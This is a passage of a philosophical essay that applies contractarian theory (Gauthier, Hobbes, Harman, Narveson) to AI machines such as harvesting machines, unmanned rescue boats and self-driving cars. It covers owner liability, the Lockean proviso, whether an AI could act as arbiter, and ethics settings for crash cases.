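The conditional cooperator is Gauthier's constrained maximizer, which cooperates with anyone who will cooperate with it. Danielson invented the reciprocal cooperator, which cooperates only if the other player would otherwise refuse to. It does as well as Gauthier's player against three of the four opponents and better against the fourth, which always cooperates. Philipps compares it to a merchant who charges a fair price only to customers who bargain for it.

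Gauthier called this player a moral monster. Danielson replied that players who are kind to unconditional cooperators indirectly support the cheats who prey on those cooperators, whereas reciprocal cooperators drive out both the cheats and their prey. Philipps likens this to a farmer who kills all his rabbits to starve the foxes. He thinks the argument loses its appeal once we picture real people in place of the rabbits, and he concludes that this attempt to derive morality from rationality fails.

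Danielson's result matters for the farmers because a self-interested owner would choose the reciprocal cooperator, which exploits trusting people. If the parties don't want such machines, they have to make the choice of disposition one of the terms of the bargain instead of leaving it to each owner.

Programs that read each other can also get stuck. If one copies its opponent's move and the other does the opposite, no pair of moves satisfies both, and they may loop forever. Danielson wrote approximations of both kinds of cooperator that cooperate with copies of themselves, although Gauthier's kind, at least, can't play coherently against every possible program. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, conditional strategies are more convincing as designs for agents than as moves in a game. A person who reveals an intention to cooperate can still drop it when it is time to act,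 whereas a program is a fixed procedure.

Later researchers have built morality into agents that learn. *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes agents that play repeated games, such as the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, with rewards designed to represent different ethical systems, some based on consequences and others on norms. Designers who do this don't have to give the agent a reason to accept the game's payoffs, because they can change them.

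An owner can use a machine's fixed procedure to coerce others as easily as to reassure them. Philipps describes two Dutch farmers whose fields lie behind the same dike. Before a storm, each would like the other to do the repairs, but if neither does them, both fields flood. Game theorists call this Chicken. Suppose the first farmer relies on a machine for such work and permanently sets it not to repair the dike. The second farmer then has to do all the repairs himself, since he would rather lose a day's work than his crops. The lock that made the machine trustworthy at harvest time now makes the first farmer's threat to leave the dike unrepaired credible. Philipps suggests that lawmakers may have more reason to intervene in games like Chicken than in the prisoner's dilemma. The parties to a bargain would likewise need rules about which settings an owner may lock.

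### A bridge and its overseer

Even a reliable machine needs someone to answer for it when it goes wrong. In the sixteenth chapter of *Leviathan*, Hobbes calls a person who speaks or acts for another the actor, and the one who gives him authority the author. A church, a hospital or a bridge can have a rector, master or overseer who acts for it. But a bridge can't authorise anybody, so its overseer gets the authority to maintain it from the people who own or govern it. Hobbes adds that this is possible only under a civil government, presumably because nobody securely owns a bridge without a government.

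The harvesting machine fits this model quite well. Its owner can appoint an overseer to buy its fuel, arrange its repairs and pay for any damage. None of this makes the machine a party to any agreement or requires it to want anything. If the farmers agree that the machine must stay out of the second farmer's field, their agreement binds the overseer, who must keep the machine out.

The model fits less well when the AI makes the agreement itself. Unlike a bridge, an AI might order seed or sell a harvest for its owner, which makes the AI the actor and the owner the author in Hobbes's terms. Under Hobbes's rule, a covenant made by an actor with authority binds the author as if he had made it himself, but if the actor only pretends to have authority, the covenant binds the actor alone. This works for a dishonest steward, because the seller can pursue him. But if an AI orders a thousand sacks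 of seed that its owner never authorised, the rule leaves the seller with a claim against something that has nothing to lose. The parties would need a different rule, for example that owners answer for whatever their machines agree to.

### A sovereign that promises nothing

The sovereign is not a party to the main bargain in Hobbes's *Leviathan*. In chapter 17, people covenant with one another, each agreeing to authorise everything the sovereign does on condition that the others do the same. Hobbes explains in the next chapter why the sovereign couldn't join them. He can't covenant with the people as a single body, because they aren't one until they have a sovereign. If he covenanted with each of them separately, there would be no judge to decide whether he had kept his word, and they would have to fight about it. Since the sovereign is not bound by the covenant, he can't break it, and subjects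 can't escape it by accusing him of doing so.

Farmers without a court might agree with one another to accept an AI's rulings on boundaries and water, and give it machines to enforce them. The AI wouldn't have to sign or gain anything. Hobbes says that nobody should judge a dispute if he stands to profit from one side winning. An AI without interests meets that condition better than any human judge, as long as nobody with an interest in the dispute controls it.

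But Hobbes's covenant binds the subjects and leaves the sovereign free, while the farmers presumably want rules that limit what the AI may do to them. Hobbes could accept an unbound sovereign partly because he expected the sovereign's interests to restrain him. He thought a king gets his riches, power and honour from the wealth and strength of his subjects, so a king who ruins them ruins himself. An AI without interests loses nothing if the farmers starve, so its builders would have to give it the concern for the farmers' prosperity that Hobbes expected a king to have out of self-interest.

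It also matters who can reset the AI. If the first farmer can do it alone, he is the real sovereign. If the farmers can do it by majority vote, their assembly is sovereign and the AI is only its officer. Hampton calls Hobbes's bargain an alienation contract, because people give up their right to judge their own disputes. Farmers who kept the power to dismiss the AI would only be lending it that right. This seems much safer, but the farmers could then quarrel over when to dismiss it, which brings back some of the trouble Hobbes wanted to end.

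Questions like these already arise when governments use AI. Chung and Schiff (2025), in *AI and the Social Contract*, compared AI governance with five social contract theories, including Hobbes's, and found deficits in accountability, participation, fairness and the protection of rights. They recommend a hybrid of all five, taking accountability from Hobbes. This is a little surprising, since Hobbes's sovereign doesn't have to answer to his subjects. It makes more sense if the AI is an officer that a human sovereign can hold to account.

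### Machines that work out the agreement

The bridge and the sovereign both leave open what an AI should do in a case the parties never discussed. Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, propose that it estimate what the people affected would agree to. They think of a contract as an agreement that self-interested agents enter without being deceived, manipulated or coerced, because each expects to do better than with their best alternative.

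Working out the ideal agreement may take more time and computing power than the AI has, so Levine and colleagues give it cheaper methods as well. It can bring people together to negotiate, simulate their negotiation, ask what would happen if everybody followed a certain rule, or apply a rule that earlier bargaining produced. A rescue boat with seconds to act would apply a rule, while one planning next summer's patrols could ask the bathers. In one version of the proposal, the AI chooses the method with the highest expected value of

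(Δu₁ × Δu₂ × … × Δu_N) − C

where each Δu is one person's gain over what they would have without cooperating, N is the number of agents affected, and C is the cost of using the method. The product is the one that Nash's rule maximises, so an AI without interests can't be one of the N, any more than M could. It calculates the bargain without taking part in it.

Subtracting a computing cost from the product of people's gains makes the recommendation depend on the units used to measure those gains. Nash's rule alone would recommend the same division in any unit. Suppose a simple rule would give A and B gains of 5 units each at no cost, while simulated bargaining would give them 6 each at a cost of 15. The simple rule scores 25 and the simulation scores 36 − 15, or 21, so the AI should use the simple rule. But if we count A's grain in half-units, the simple rule scores 50 and the simulation scores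 72 − 15, or 57, so the AI should simulate. Levine and colleagues offer the formula as only one way to express their idea, but any version that weighs people's gains against computing costs needs a common scale for both.

The owner may also want to choose that scale. He pays for the computing, while the people whose agreement the AI is guessing at bear most of the harm from a bad guess. If he can set C himself, he has reason to set it high, so that the AI uses quick methods. The other parties should therefore bargain over the value of C.

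In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) object to the common assumption that an AI should satisfy the preferences of its user, its developer or humanity as a whole. They propose that each AI follow standards suited to its social role, negotiated by everyone with a relevant stake. A rescue boat and a household assistant would then follow different rules, and neither would simply do what its owner wanted. The aim is to let people with different values benefit from AI while limiting the harm it does. This is close to what the farmers need, except that a contractarian would ask whether each person with a stake also has something to offer or withhold.

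Both proposals use the word "contractualist" for agreements that serve mutual benefit, which usually define contractarianism. Levine and colleagues mention Scanlon's standard of reasonable rejection in a footnote, as a different goal that an AI could have. Marcos-Vidal, Abbo and Belpaeme (2026) do build on Scanlon in *A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making*, and keep his original rule against adding up different people's reasons. Yet they too call the procedure "virtual bargaining", so neither "contractualist" nor "virtual bargaining" reliably shows which theory a researcher has in mind. The difference between the theories affects what the AI would do, because a person with no bargaining power can still have the strongest objection.

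### Legal duties without legal personhood

Lawyers have considered whether an AI could have duties of its own without joining any agreement. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues argue in *Law-Following AI* (2025) that AI agents in high-stakes settings should refuse to break important laws, even when the people they work for order it. They propose that the law impose duties directly on such agents, and they don't think this requires giving them the rights of legal persons.

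Salib and Goldstein would give an AI contract rights so that it has something to lose, whereas a law-following AI has duties and may have nothing to lose. The law therefore has to work through the AI's design and the people responsible for it. If the AI breaks the law, a court could order its owner to pay compensation or stop using it. The AI's duty is still useful because it gives engineers a standard to build to and courts a way to describe what went wrong. If only people had duties, an AI might do something that would be a crime for a person, and it could be hard to find anyone who had intended it.

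Roman law imposed duties on slaves and punished them for their crimes, but didn't treat them as persons with rights of their own. That was a terrible wrong because slaves had lives that could go well or badly. Such an arrangement can't harm an AI without interests, but this defence of giving an AI duties without rights works only if it really has no interests.

### A duty or a specification

A bridge designed to carry forty tonnes has no duty to carry them. The forty tonnes are a specification, and the duty to meet it belongs to the builder. One could say the same about the AI in the rescue boat. If it sits idle while a stranger drowns, it has only malfunctioned, though an engineer, an owner or an inspector may have failed in a duty.

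Contractarians have good reason to accept this answer. Their explanation of why rules bind people doesn't apply to the boat, which does no better with the rules than without them. Critics complain that the theory can't explain guilt, because a contractarian who breaks a rule has reason only to be annoyed with himself for acting irrationally. The boat doesn't have even that reason, because it hasn't acted against any aim of its own.

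The other answer starts from the fact that an AI, unlike a bridge, can understand a rule, recognise that it applies to a case nobody foresaw, and refuse an order because the rule forbids it. People can point out its mistakes, and it can correct them. The law also holds people to duties whether or not they gain by obeying. Mintoff distinguishes two replies to someone who asks why he should be moral. We can try to show that his own reason recommends morality, or we can deny that morality has to be justified by each person's reason. Those who give the second reply can say that the boat has a duty to rescue the stranger, although it has no reason of its own to do so.

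Gauthier gave the first reply, so a contractarian who follows him should probably call the rule a specification. The parties don't lose much by calling it that, since they want the boat to behave in a certain way and can hold its builders and owner responsible if it doesn't. But an owner can usually change his machine's specification whenever he likes, and the other parties have to prevent that. When the second farmer bargains for a rule that keeps the machine out of his field, he needs the first farmer to agree not to change the rule without his consent.

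## Which constraints the parties would agree to

Both farmers want a rule against raiding because both have crops to lose. The same reasoning supports a general rule of mutual non-interference, under which nobody kills, injures or robs anybody else. Hobbes thought that even the strongest person needs such a rule, because the weakest can kill him by a secret plot or by joining forces with others. A strong farmer gives up more by not raiding than a weak one does, but he still has reason to want the rule, because he can't guard his own field while he is asleep or raiding someone else's.

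Gauthier calls a constraint productive if some people expect to do better with it than without it and nobody expects to do worse. A redistributive constraint benefits some people at the expense of others, who will accept it only if forced. The rule against raiding is productive because it raises each farmer's payoff from 1 to 3. A rule that restrained only the second farmer would be redistributive, since the first farmer's payoff would rise from 1 to 4 and the second's would fall from 1 to 0. Most people think it is worse to harm someone than to fail to help him, and the philosopher Gilbert Harman explained this by the fact that rich and poor both gain from general restraint.

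### The Lockean proviso

The farmers can't say who gains from a rule until they know what each of them starts with. Gauthier sets these starting points with a constraint that applies before they bargain. It comes from John Locke, the seventeenth-century English philosopher, who held that people can acquire unowned land by working on it as long as they leave "enough, and as good" for others. Robert Nozick, a twentieth-century American libertarian, thought the purpose of this condition was to prevent anyone's acquisitions from making other people worse off.

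Gauthier extended the condition to everything people do to one another, provided they hope to cooperate. Lehning (1990), in *Right constraints?*, quotes two versions from *Morals by Agreement*. In the first, nobody may worsen another person's situation except where necessary to avoid worsening their own. In the second, the proviso "prohibits bettering one's situation through interaction that worsens the situation of another".

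"Worse" here means worse than the other person would have expected to fare in my absence. In Gauthier's example, I worsen your situation if I push you into a river, because without me you would be dry, but not if I find you in the river and leave you there, because you would have been in it anyway. A lifeguard who leaves you there does worsen your situation, but only because he already has a duty to rescue you.

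The second version also requires that I end up better off than I would have been in your absence. This has some surprising results.

| | Are you worse off than in my absence? | Am I better off than in your absence? | Does the proviso forbid it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **I take the crop you grew** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **I force you to work for me** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **I leave you in the river** | No | No | No |
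| **I dump waste upstream and kill your fish** | Yes | No | No |

The last case is Gauthier's own. Someone upstream dumps waste into a river, and would do so even if nobody lived downstream. He therefore isn't taking advantage of the person downstream, as long as the two have no other dealings.

The proviso also gives people some rights before they reach any agreement. A woman alone on an island could use her own strength and nobody else's, so anyone who forces her to work gains from her presence and leaves her worse off. For the same reason, she has a claim to what she makes. Someone who takes it must compensate her fully, so that she is no worse off than if he had never come along, but he doesn't have to pay the higher price she could have got by holding out.

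The first farmer would base his claim to his harvesting machine on this argument, but it may not entitle him to the machine's full value. Torek points out in *Liberties, Not Rights* (1994) that a crop is the product of fertile land as well as labour. If I farm the best land and you would have farmed it if I hadn't been there, you can take some of my crop without being better off than you would have been without me. Likewise, if the first farmer built his machine from the only good iron in the district, and the second farmer would otherwise have used that iron, the second can apparently take some of the machine's value. The proviso therefore protects the work the first farmer put into the machine more securely than the materials.

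### Masters and slaves

Gauthier has to explain why self-interested people would accept any constraint before they have made a bargain. In *Morals by Agreement* he describes a society where masters spend a lot on coercing slaves, who suffer from it. Suppose a master gets 6 units from a slave's work after paying 2 for guards, and the slave gets 1. If the master dismissed the guards and the slave kept serving voluntarily, they might get 8 and 3. Both would gain, so this looks like a bargain rational people would strike.

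But once the guards have gone, the former slave can do better by working for himself. He agreed to serve only because of the guards, so he no longer has a reason to keep the agreement. Gauthier concludes that people can expect others to keep terms voluntarily only if the terms don't depend on earlier coercion.

Gauthier uses a similar argument against the economist James Buchanan, who would start the bargain from whatever people hold after raiding one another and defending themselves. On Buchanan's view, a successful raider could demand a permanent payment for giving up his raids. As Torek explains, Gauthier replies that nobody would benefit from a return to raiding, so the raider's threat to resume is empty. Paying him would also encourage other people to raid first and bargain afterwards.

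This reply works only if coercion is no longer profitable. Suppose the master would get 3 units without the slave's work, but 6 by coercing him, after paying for guards. The master's threat to bring the guards back is then credible, and the former slave may keep serving because of it. Machines could make the threat stronger. If machine guards cost almost nothing, the master gets nearly 8 units by coercion and has little reason to free anyone.

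Gauthier concedes that people with better technology can often violate the proviso and still get others to go along with them. He calls this acquiescence, to distinguish it from willing compliance. His argument assumes that the parties are equally rational, and he treats a technological advantage as a kind of superior rationality. The concession is a large one for a theory that might be applied to powerful machines, because it means the proviso is most secure among people who are already roughly equal and does little for anyone too weak to bargain.

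One critic also objects that a slave might do well by committing himself to refuse any terms that depend on coercion, but a master might do just as well by committing himself to refuse all other terms. Gauthier has to show that the slave's commitment is more rational than the master's, not just that it would be better for the slave.

Lehning finds it odd that the rights in a theory called morals by agreement are not themselves a product of agreement, and suggests that the parties should first agree on their starting positions. Gauthier has a second argument that partly addresses this. He imagines an ideal actor who wants to advance her own interests but doesn't know which member of society she is. He thinks she would choose the proviso because she can't risk a rule that lets others profit at her expense. But the masters know that they are masters, and Gauthier's project succeeds only if people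 who know who they are have reason to accept the same principles as she does.

### Better or worse than what?

Other critics accept the idea of a proviso but reject Gauthier's baseline. Hubin and Lambeth (1988), in *Providing for Rights*, imagine an area with only two slave owners, one horribly cruel and the other even worse. If the first owner didn't exist, the second would own all the slaves, so the first owner's slaves are better off than they would be in his absence. By Gauthier's test he hasn't worsened their situation, so the proviso doesn't forbid him to keep them. Similarly, the owner of a machine that strips his neighbour's field could defend it by pointing out that someone else's machine would have stripped the field more thoroughly.

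It is also unclear how long an absence we should imagine. If we imagine that a father had never existed, his children wouldn't exist either, and he could treat them terribly before they were worse off than they would have been without him. If we imagine him away only for the moment, the proviso becomes too strict. Two people who have helped each other for years might both want the same thing, and whoever loses would have been better off if the other had been away that day.

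The proviso also seems to forbid some things that are permissible. Suppose you injure someone and run away, and your victim pays a bounty hunter to bring you back for punishment. The bounty hunter earns a fee he wouldn't have earned without you, and you are worse off than if he had never found you. Hubin and Lambeth think he has done nothing wrong. They suggest that Gauthier could limit the proviso to a world in which nobody has yet committed an injustice, but then it would no longer give guidance on how to respond to people who have committed one.

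Another difficulty arises when people get in each other's way without meaning to. Suppose an island would grow 20 units of fruit for one man living alone but grows only 10 when two men live there. The stronger man takes all 10 and forces the other to grow him 5 more. He now has 15, which is still less than the 20 he would have had alone. It isn't clear that the proviso forbids this forced labour, since he can say that he is only limiting his own loss.

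*Getting the Baseline Right* (2016) rejects the non-interaction baseline altogether. It argues that people should compare an agreement with what would happen if they failed to agree, and that the choice of baseline can be a matter of life and death. Suppose two shipwrecked sailors reach a raft that can carry only one of them. Each has a one in four chance of surviving if they fight and a one in two chance if they draw lots, so both have good reason to draw lots. On Gauthier's baseline, however, no agreement can benefit them both, because each would have had the raft to himself if they had never met.

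This second baseline seems right for self-interested people. The sailors can't go back to a world where they never met, so it gives them no reason to refuse the lottery. But the same baseline would let the first farmer count everything his machine could seize if negotiations failed. A contractarian therefore has to either exclude force from the baseline, which is hard to justify to the strong, or allow it so that he can justify the baseline to them.

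### A machine with no position to protect

The second version of the proviso forbids nothing if we apply it directly to a machine. The harvesting machine can strip the second farmer's field and leave him with nothing to eat without violating the proviso, because nothing can better the machine's own situation. It is in the same position as the person upstream who kills the fish without gaining from it.

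The proviso has to apply to the people who use the machine. If the machine takes the second farmer's grain and brings it to the first, the first farmer is better off than he would have been in his neighbour's absence, and his neighbour is worse off. The first farmer has therefore violated the proviso, just as if he had taken the grain by hand, regardless of what the machine would lose by staying out of the field.

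However, the proviso doesn't cover damage that benefits nobody. If the machine breaks down and tramples the second farmer's wheat, the first farmer gains nothing, so he hasn't violated the proviso. The second farmer will want the bargain to cover such accidents.

Gauthier discusses accidents of this kind in his article on tort law, which decides who pays when one person causes another a loss. He thinks imposing a loss is reasonable if rational people would have agreed beforehand to allow it. They wouldn't forbid all such losses or demand compensation for every one. In *Rylands v. Fletcher*, a nineteenth-century English case, water from a mill owner's reservoir flooded a neighbour's coal mine, and the mill owner had to pay even though negligence wasn't at issue. Gauthier suggests that people in a mining district wouldn't have agreed to bear such a risk, though people in a textile district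 might have expected the mine owner to bear it. By the same reasoning, the first person to run a harvesting machine among small wheat fields has to bear the losses it causes. If everyone in the district used such machines, a person who planted something fragile beside their usual route might have to bear the loss instead.

People might still agree to leave some losses with whoever suffers them. In *Smith v. Lampe* (1933), a man saw a tugboat heading for the shore in thick fog and honked his horn to warn it. The captain mistook the sound for a navigational signal, steered towards it and ran aground. The court didn't hold the man liable. Gauthier agrees, because people want others to try to help and because learning navigational signals wouldn't have been worth the effort for the man. An AI in a rescue boat can't be discouraged from helping, but its owner might switch off the horn if he had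 to pay for every misunderstanding. Ignorance is a much weaker excuse for an AI, since it can easily store every navigational signal.

The exception for protecting oneself is harder to apply to a machine. Suppose an AI is steering an unmanned boat through a narrow channel and a swimmer is in the way. If the boat keeps going, it will kill him. If it turns, it will hit a reef and be wrecked. The AI has no position of its own to protect, so it can't claim the exception for itself. But the boat's owner would lose his boat, and he wouldn't have lost it if the swimmer hadn't been there. Gauthier's exception therefore seems to allow the owner's boat to keep going and kill the swimmer.

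Torek notes that anyone who relies on Gauthier's exception must impose the smallest loss that will protect them. This doesn't help the swimmer if the boat can avoid them only by hitting the reef. Hubin and Lambeth object that the exception has no test of proportion, so it allows someone to do any amount of harm to avoid a slight loss. If a person were at the wheel, the choice might at least be between one life and another, but with nobody on board, the owner is sacrificing the swimmer's life to avoid losing the price of a boat.

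The parties would almost certainly agree to a stricter rule that requires the boat to wreck itself to protect a swimmer, since most of them are swimmers as well as owners. If the boat costs $200,000 and has to do this once in a million outings, the rule costs its owner an average of 20 cents an outing. The parties might hesitate to demand this of a human captain, who may not keep a promise to die on the reef, but an AI that has no fear of being wrecked doesn't raise that problem.

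The parties could still let an owner damage other people's property to save his own, provided he pays for the damage. In *Vincent v. Lake Erie* (1910), a shipowner kept his ship tied to a dock during a storm after his right to be there had expired, and the ship did $500 of damage to the dock. The court found that he had acted reasonably but made him pay. Gauthier thinks rational people would agree to this rule in advance, because it lets someone escape a serious danger without passing the cost on to anyone else. An unmanned boat could follow the same rule, with its owner paying. The rule doesn't extend to killing the swimmer, because the owner can't restore a dead person to his earlier position.

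### One swimmer and five

Protecting property doesn't justify killing the swimmer, but saving more lives might. Suppose six swimmers decide, before they enter the water, whether the rescue boat may run over one of them if that is the only way to save the other five from drowning. Each is equally likely to be in any of the six places.

Six self-interested people must decide whether to permit killing one of them to save the other five, and each is equally likely to be the one killed. If they forbid it, five will die, so each has a 5/6 chance of dying. If they permit it, one will die, so each has a 1/6 chance. All six would therefore choose to permit it. On these assumptions, there is no constraint against killing one person to save five.

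The result changes if people know something about where they are likely to be. Someone gains from the permission only if she is more likely to be among the five than to be the one in the boat's path. Suppose a beach has 600 regular bathers, of whom 500 always swim in groups of five and 100 always swim alone. Once a year, the boat faces a choice between a group and a lone swimmer. If the parties permit the boat to run over the lone swimmer, each lone swimmer's annual risk of death in such cases rises from zero to 1 in 100, while each group swimmer's falls from 1 in 100 to zero. The permission saves four lives a year on balance, but it is redistributive, and the 100 lone swimmers will refuse it.

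The group swimmers might be able to buy the lone swimmers' consent. For every lone swimmer who takes on a risk of 1 in 100, five group swimmers escape the same risk. If they all value their safety about equally, the five can pay the lone swimmer more than she needs to accept the risk and still come out ahead. A contractarian has no obvious reason to forbid such a deal, though many people would find it repugnant.

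Gauthier's two standpoints seem to give different answers here. His ideal actor doesn't know whether she swims alone, so she would reason like the six swimmers and accept the permission. A real woman who loves swimming alone would reject it unless someone paid her. Gauthier also denies that rational people would simply agree to maximise total welfare, so he can't dismiss her objection by appealing to the number of lives saved.

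The proviso doesn't protect the lone swimmer either. If she weren't there, the boat would reach the five without difficulty, so they don't gain from her presence. Her death is a side effect of their rescue, like the death of the fish downstream. The proviso does forbid a surgeon from cutting up a healthy person to save five patients, at least if we treat the surgeon as acting for the patients, because they would all die without that person and so gain from his presence. It therefore distinguishes using someone from harming someone who is merely in the way. Many people draw a similar distinction, but most of them would probably still want the boat to spare the swimmer.

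The parties may have a better reason to agree to a constraint if permitting the act would make people afraid. In *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles*, Bracanović recalls the philosopher John Harris's idea of a survival lottery. Everyone gets a number, and whenever two or more patients need organs, a computer picks a healthy person at random for doctors to kill. The scheme would save lives, and doctors couldn't choose the victims, but people might live in terror of it.

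We can add this fear to the swimmers' calculation. Let p be the chance that someone will be involved in such a case in a given year, V the value she puts on her life, and F the cost to her of living with the permission. She accepts it if

p(b − a)V > F

Suppose p is one in a million and she values small reductions in her risk of death at $10 million per life. If all six places are equally likely, the left side is 10 × (5/6 − 1/6), or about $6.67 a year. She will reject the permission if it lowers the value of her swimming by more than that.

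This makes the constraint depend on psychology. Some people might be more afraid of a boat that would let them drown to spare someone else. People may also get used to a permission they rarely hear about. If the parties rely on fear to justify the constraint, they have to be ready to give it up when the fear goes away.

Careful swimmers have a more stable objection. They can reduce their chance of being among the five by staying out of rough water, but they can't do much to avoid a boat on its way to rescue someone else. The permission would make them bear some of the risk of other people's recklessness, and it might encourage the reckless to swim further out. People who expect to be careful therefore have reason to resist it even if they don't know exactly where they will be.

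### Ethics settings for cars

Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller applied this kind of reasoning to self-driving cars in 2017. They asked whether each passenger should choose how the car behaves when it can't avoid killing someone, or whether the government should impose one setting on everybody. In Bracanović's account of their argument, some people might at first be willing to let their cars sacrifice them to save a larger number of others. They would then notice that selfish passengers were taking advantage of them, and would switch to selfish settings too. More people would die than if all the cars minimised deaths.

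An example shows why this is a prisoner's dilemma. In a city of 100,000 people, everyone rides and walks equally often. Ten times a year, a car has to kill either its only passenger or two pedestrians. Ten passengers die each year if all the cars minimise deaths, and 20 pedestrians die if they all protect their passengers. The table gives one person's annual risk of death, in chances per 100,000, so lower numbers are better.

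| | Everyone else's car minimises deaths | Everyone else's car protects its passenger |
|---|---|---|
| **My car minimises deaths** | 10 | 30 |
| **My car protects me** | 0 | 20 |

Each person reduces their own risk by 10 if their car protects them, whatever other people do. But if everyone's car does this, everyone faces a risk of 20 when they could have had 10. Gogoll and Müller conclude that the government should require all cars to minimise harm to everyone affected. They present this as the result of a contractarian thought experiment, since each person has reason to accept the rule if it also binds the others.

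The argument assumes that people regularly switch between riding and walking. Someone who rides everywhere faces no risk if all cars protect their passengers, but the mandatory setting puts her in danger. Someone who always walks gains a great deal from the mandatory setting, but he has no car, so he can't offer to change its setting in return. As with the swimmers, people agree most easily if they don't know which role they will have, or if they expect to spend time in every role.

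Bracanović rejects both personal and mandatory settings and thinks cars should have no rules for choosing one life over another. He argues that a mandatory setting would take away people's ability to make their own moral decisions and would use some people merely as a means to save others. A German government commission on automated driving similarly concluded that nobody may offset one person's life against the lives of others. Neither objection is decisive for a contractarian, who asks only whether each party would prefer to have the rule.

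Bracanović also predicts that a mandatory setting would cause widespread anxiety, because far more people use roads than visit hospitals where five patients happen to need compatible organs. Such anxiety would matter to the parties, but he acknowledges that the setting might instead reassure people by making them safer, and says he isn't trying to settle the empirical question. He also objects that the setting's victims would die only because they happened to be in the wrong place, but this is equally true of people who die when cars have no ethics settings. Such a car still has to do something, such as brake in a straight line, and the parties can compare the risks of that policy with those of the others.

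Buyers' reluctance may be a bigger obstacle to a mandatory setting. *Personal ethical settings for driverless cars and the utility paradox* reports a survey in Britain and Japan in which every mandatory setting attracted fewer potential buyers than a driverless car whose setting the survey left unspecified. Most Japanese respondents wanted cars to prioritize pedestrians, while British respondents disagreed about the best setting. If driverless cars prevent many ordinary accidents, a mandatory setting that deters buyers could lead to more deaths than it prevents in the rare cases it governs. The paper suggests that personal settings might reduce casualties most, at least at first. Gogoll and Müller's argument is about people who already have driverless cars, but a bargain also has to attract people who could keep driving conventional cars.

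An unmanned rescue boat avoids much of this problem because it has no passenger to protect. A selfish setting would protect only the owner's property, and the owner may be a swimmer on other days. The parties should find it easier to agree that such boats must give way to people than on when a car may sacrifice its passenger.

On Scanlon's account, a pedestrian who never rides in a car doesn't need to offer anything in return for protection. His objection to a rule that lets cars kill him to save their passengers is as strong as that of someone who both walks and rides. But a passenger who would die under the opposite rule has an equally serious objection, as the surgeon's five patients do. *Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* describes a system in which the car directly weighs the claims of the road users around it, and notes that this only partly fits Scanlon's theory. The car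 doesn't look for principles that nobody could reasonably reject, so people have to find them.

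## Which duties of aid the parties would agree to

The parties could agree that a rescue boat must not run anyone over without agreeing that it must go out to a drowning stranger. Most people think the duty not to harm is stronger than the duty to help, which is why they object to a surgeon who kills one healthy person to save five patients.

Gilbert Harman thought bargaining could explain why people consider it worse to harm someone than to fail to help. In a 1975 article, published in Spanish as *Una defensa del relativismo moral* (2015), he finds this difference puzzling if morality comes from sympathy, presumably because five dying patients deserve more sympathy than one healthy one. The difference makes more sense if morality is a compromise among people with different amounts of wealth and power. Rich and poor, strong and weak all benefit if people try not to harm each other. But if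 everyone also had to do as much as possible for people in need, the rich and strong would provide most of the help and get little in return. They therefore resist a strong duty of aid, and the two sides settle on a weaker one.

In Harman's sense, people have an agreement when each intends to act in a certain way provided that the others do too, even if they never met to negotiate it. *Justice and Moral Bargaining* (1983) illustrates this with Hume's example of two people rowing a boat, who adjust to each other until they row at the same rate, usually somewhere between the rates they would each prefer. The importance people attach to helping, compared with not harming, is a similar compromise, and it keeps changing. If this is right, a machine that makes helping much less burdensome should change the compromise, because the rich and strong would lose less by agreeing to help.

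### Doubts about Harman's explanation

In *Harman's Moral Relativism*, Loren Lomasky asks why such bargaining would produce any duty of aid. The rich can foresee that they will often have to give charity and will hardly ever receive it, so if they are self-interested they should reject even a very weak duty. Lomasky also cites Christopher New's case of a strong, poor man and a weak, rich one. The strong man could take the rich man's wealth and has little to fear from him, so even a ban on harm looks like a bad bargain for the strong man. Hobbes would answer that the strong man is still vulnerable when he sleeps. The point about charity is harder to answer, although it may not apply to emergencies, which can happen to the rich too.

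Disease creates a different problem for Harman. In *Relativism and Rights*, Lomasky (1980) observes that rich and poor are about equally prone to degenerative disease. If moral rules reflect what each side stands to gain, the two sides should agree more easily to redistribute organs than income. But most societies tax incomes and forbid doctors to take organs by force. Fear of a survival lottery may partly explain the difference, but unequal wealth doesn't seem to.

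Lomasky also doubts that the explanation would justify anything, even if it is true. If people found out that they regard the duty of aid as weak only because the rich had refused to accept a stronger one, they would probably lose some confidence that failing to help is less serious than harming. Harman replied that this objection assumes moral relativism is false. On his version of relativism, we can properly say that it was wrong of someone to do something only in relation to an agreement that the person shares. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004), many philosophers are quite critical of relativism, but it has several prominent defenders, including Harman. Lomasky answered that Harman had used our intuitions about harm and aid as evidence for relativism, so he can't dismiss them when they count against it.

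Harman said in 1975 that he was explaining this part of our morality, not endorsing it. He also thought people could criticise an agreement by appealing to its own principles. If the agreement included a principle against forcing terms on people in a much weaker position, for example, the poor could invoke it against a weak duty of aid that the rich had forced on them. Gauthier can't separate explanation from justification so easily, because he thinks the bargain justifies the duty. He has to show that people would accept a weak duty of aid on fair terms, not just that the rich managed to get one.

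### Narveson's case against enforcing aid

Narveson argues that rational people would not agree to any enforceable duty of aid. In *A Contractarian Case for Libertarianism*, he gives everyone a veto over the basic rules. People can reasonably insist that others not harm them, since avoiding harm is usually easy, but not that everyone else benefit them, since benefits are harder to produce and people have less motive to produce them. Refusing to help a desperate man leaves him no worse off than he already was. Others may frown on the refusal or persuade people to join an insurance network for such cases, but they may not force anyone to help.

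Narveson thinks people have a moral duty to help others when doing so is only a small burden. Gilabert (2006) explains in *Basic Positive Duties of Justice and Narveson's Libertarian Challenge* that Narveson regards this as a duty of virtue, which others may encourage but not enforce. His reason for the duty is that "you never know", since anyone might have an accident or fall ill when there is no chance to pay for help.

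Gilabert asks why people who all face this risk wouldn't agree to a compulsory scheme. Narveson would have to answer by appealing to what he calls the Silver Rule, under which we consider both how likely we are to need help and how likely we are to be able to give it. Very rich people seldom need help they can't buy, so they would prefer a voluntary scheme.

Gilabert argues that this leads to a dilemma. If bargainers may use everything they know about their own power, the strong might also reject a general ban on harm, since they could sometimes gain more by robbing the weak than by cooperating. He gives the European conquest of America as an example. But if bargainers don't know which position they occupy, they have reason to accept an enforceable duty of aid. Suppose people need 4.5 units to meet their basic needs. One scheme gives A 4 and B 6, and another gives them 4.5 and 5.5. Someone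 who didn't know whether she was A or B would choose the second, because it removes the risk of destitution and still leaves B fairly well off.

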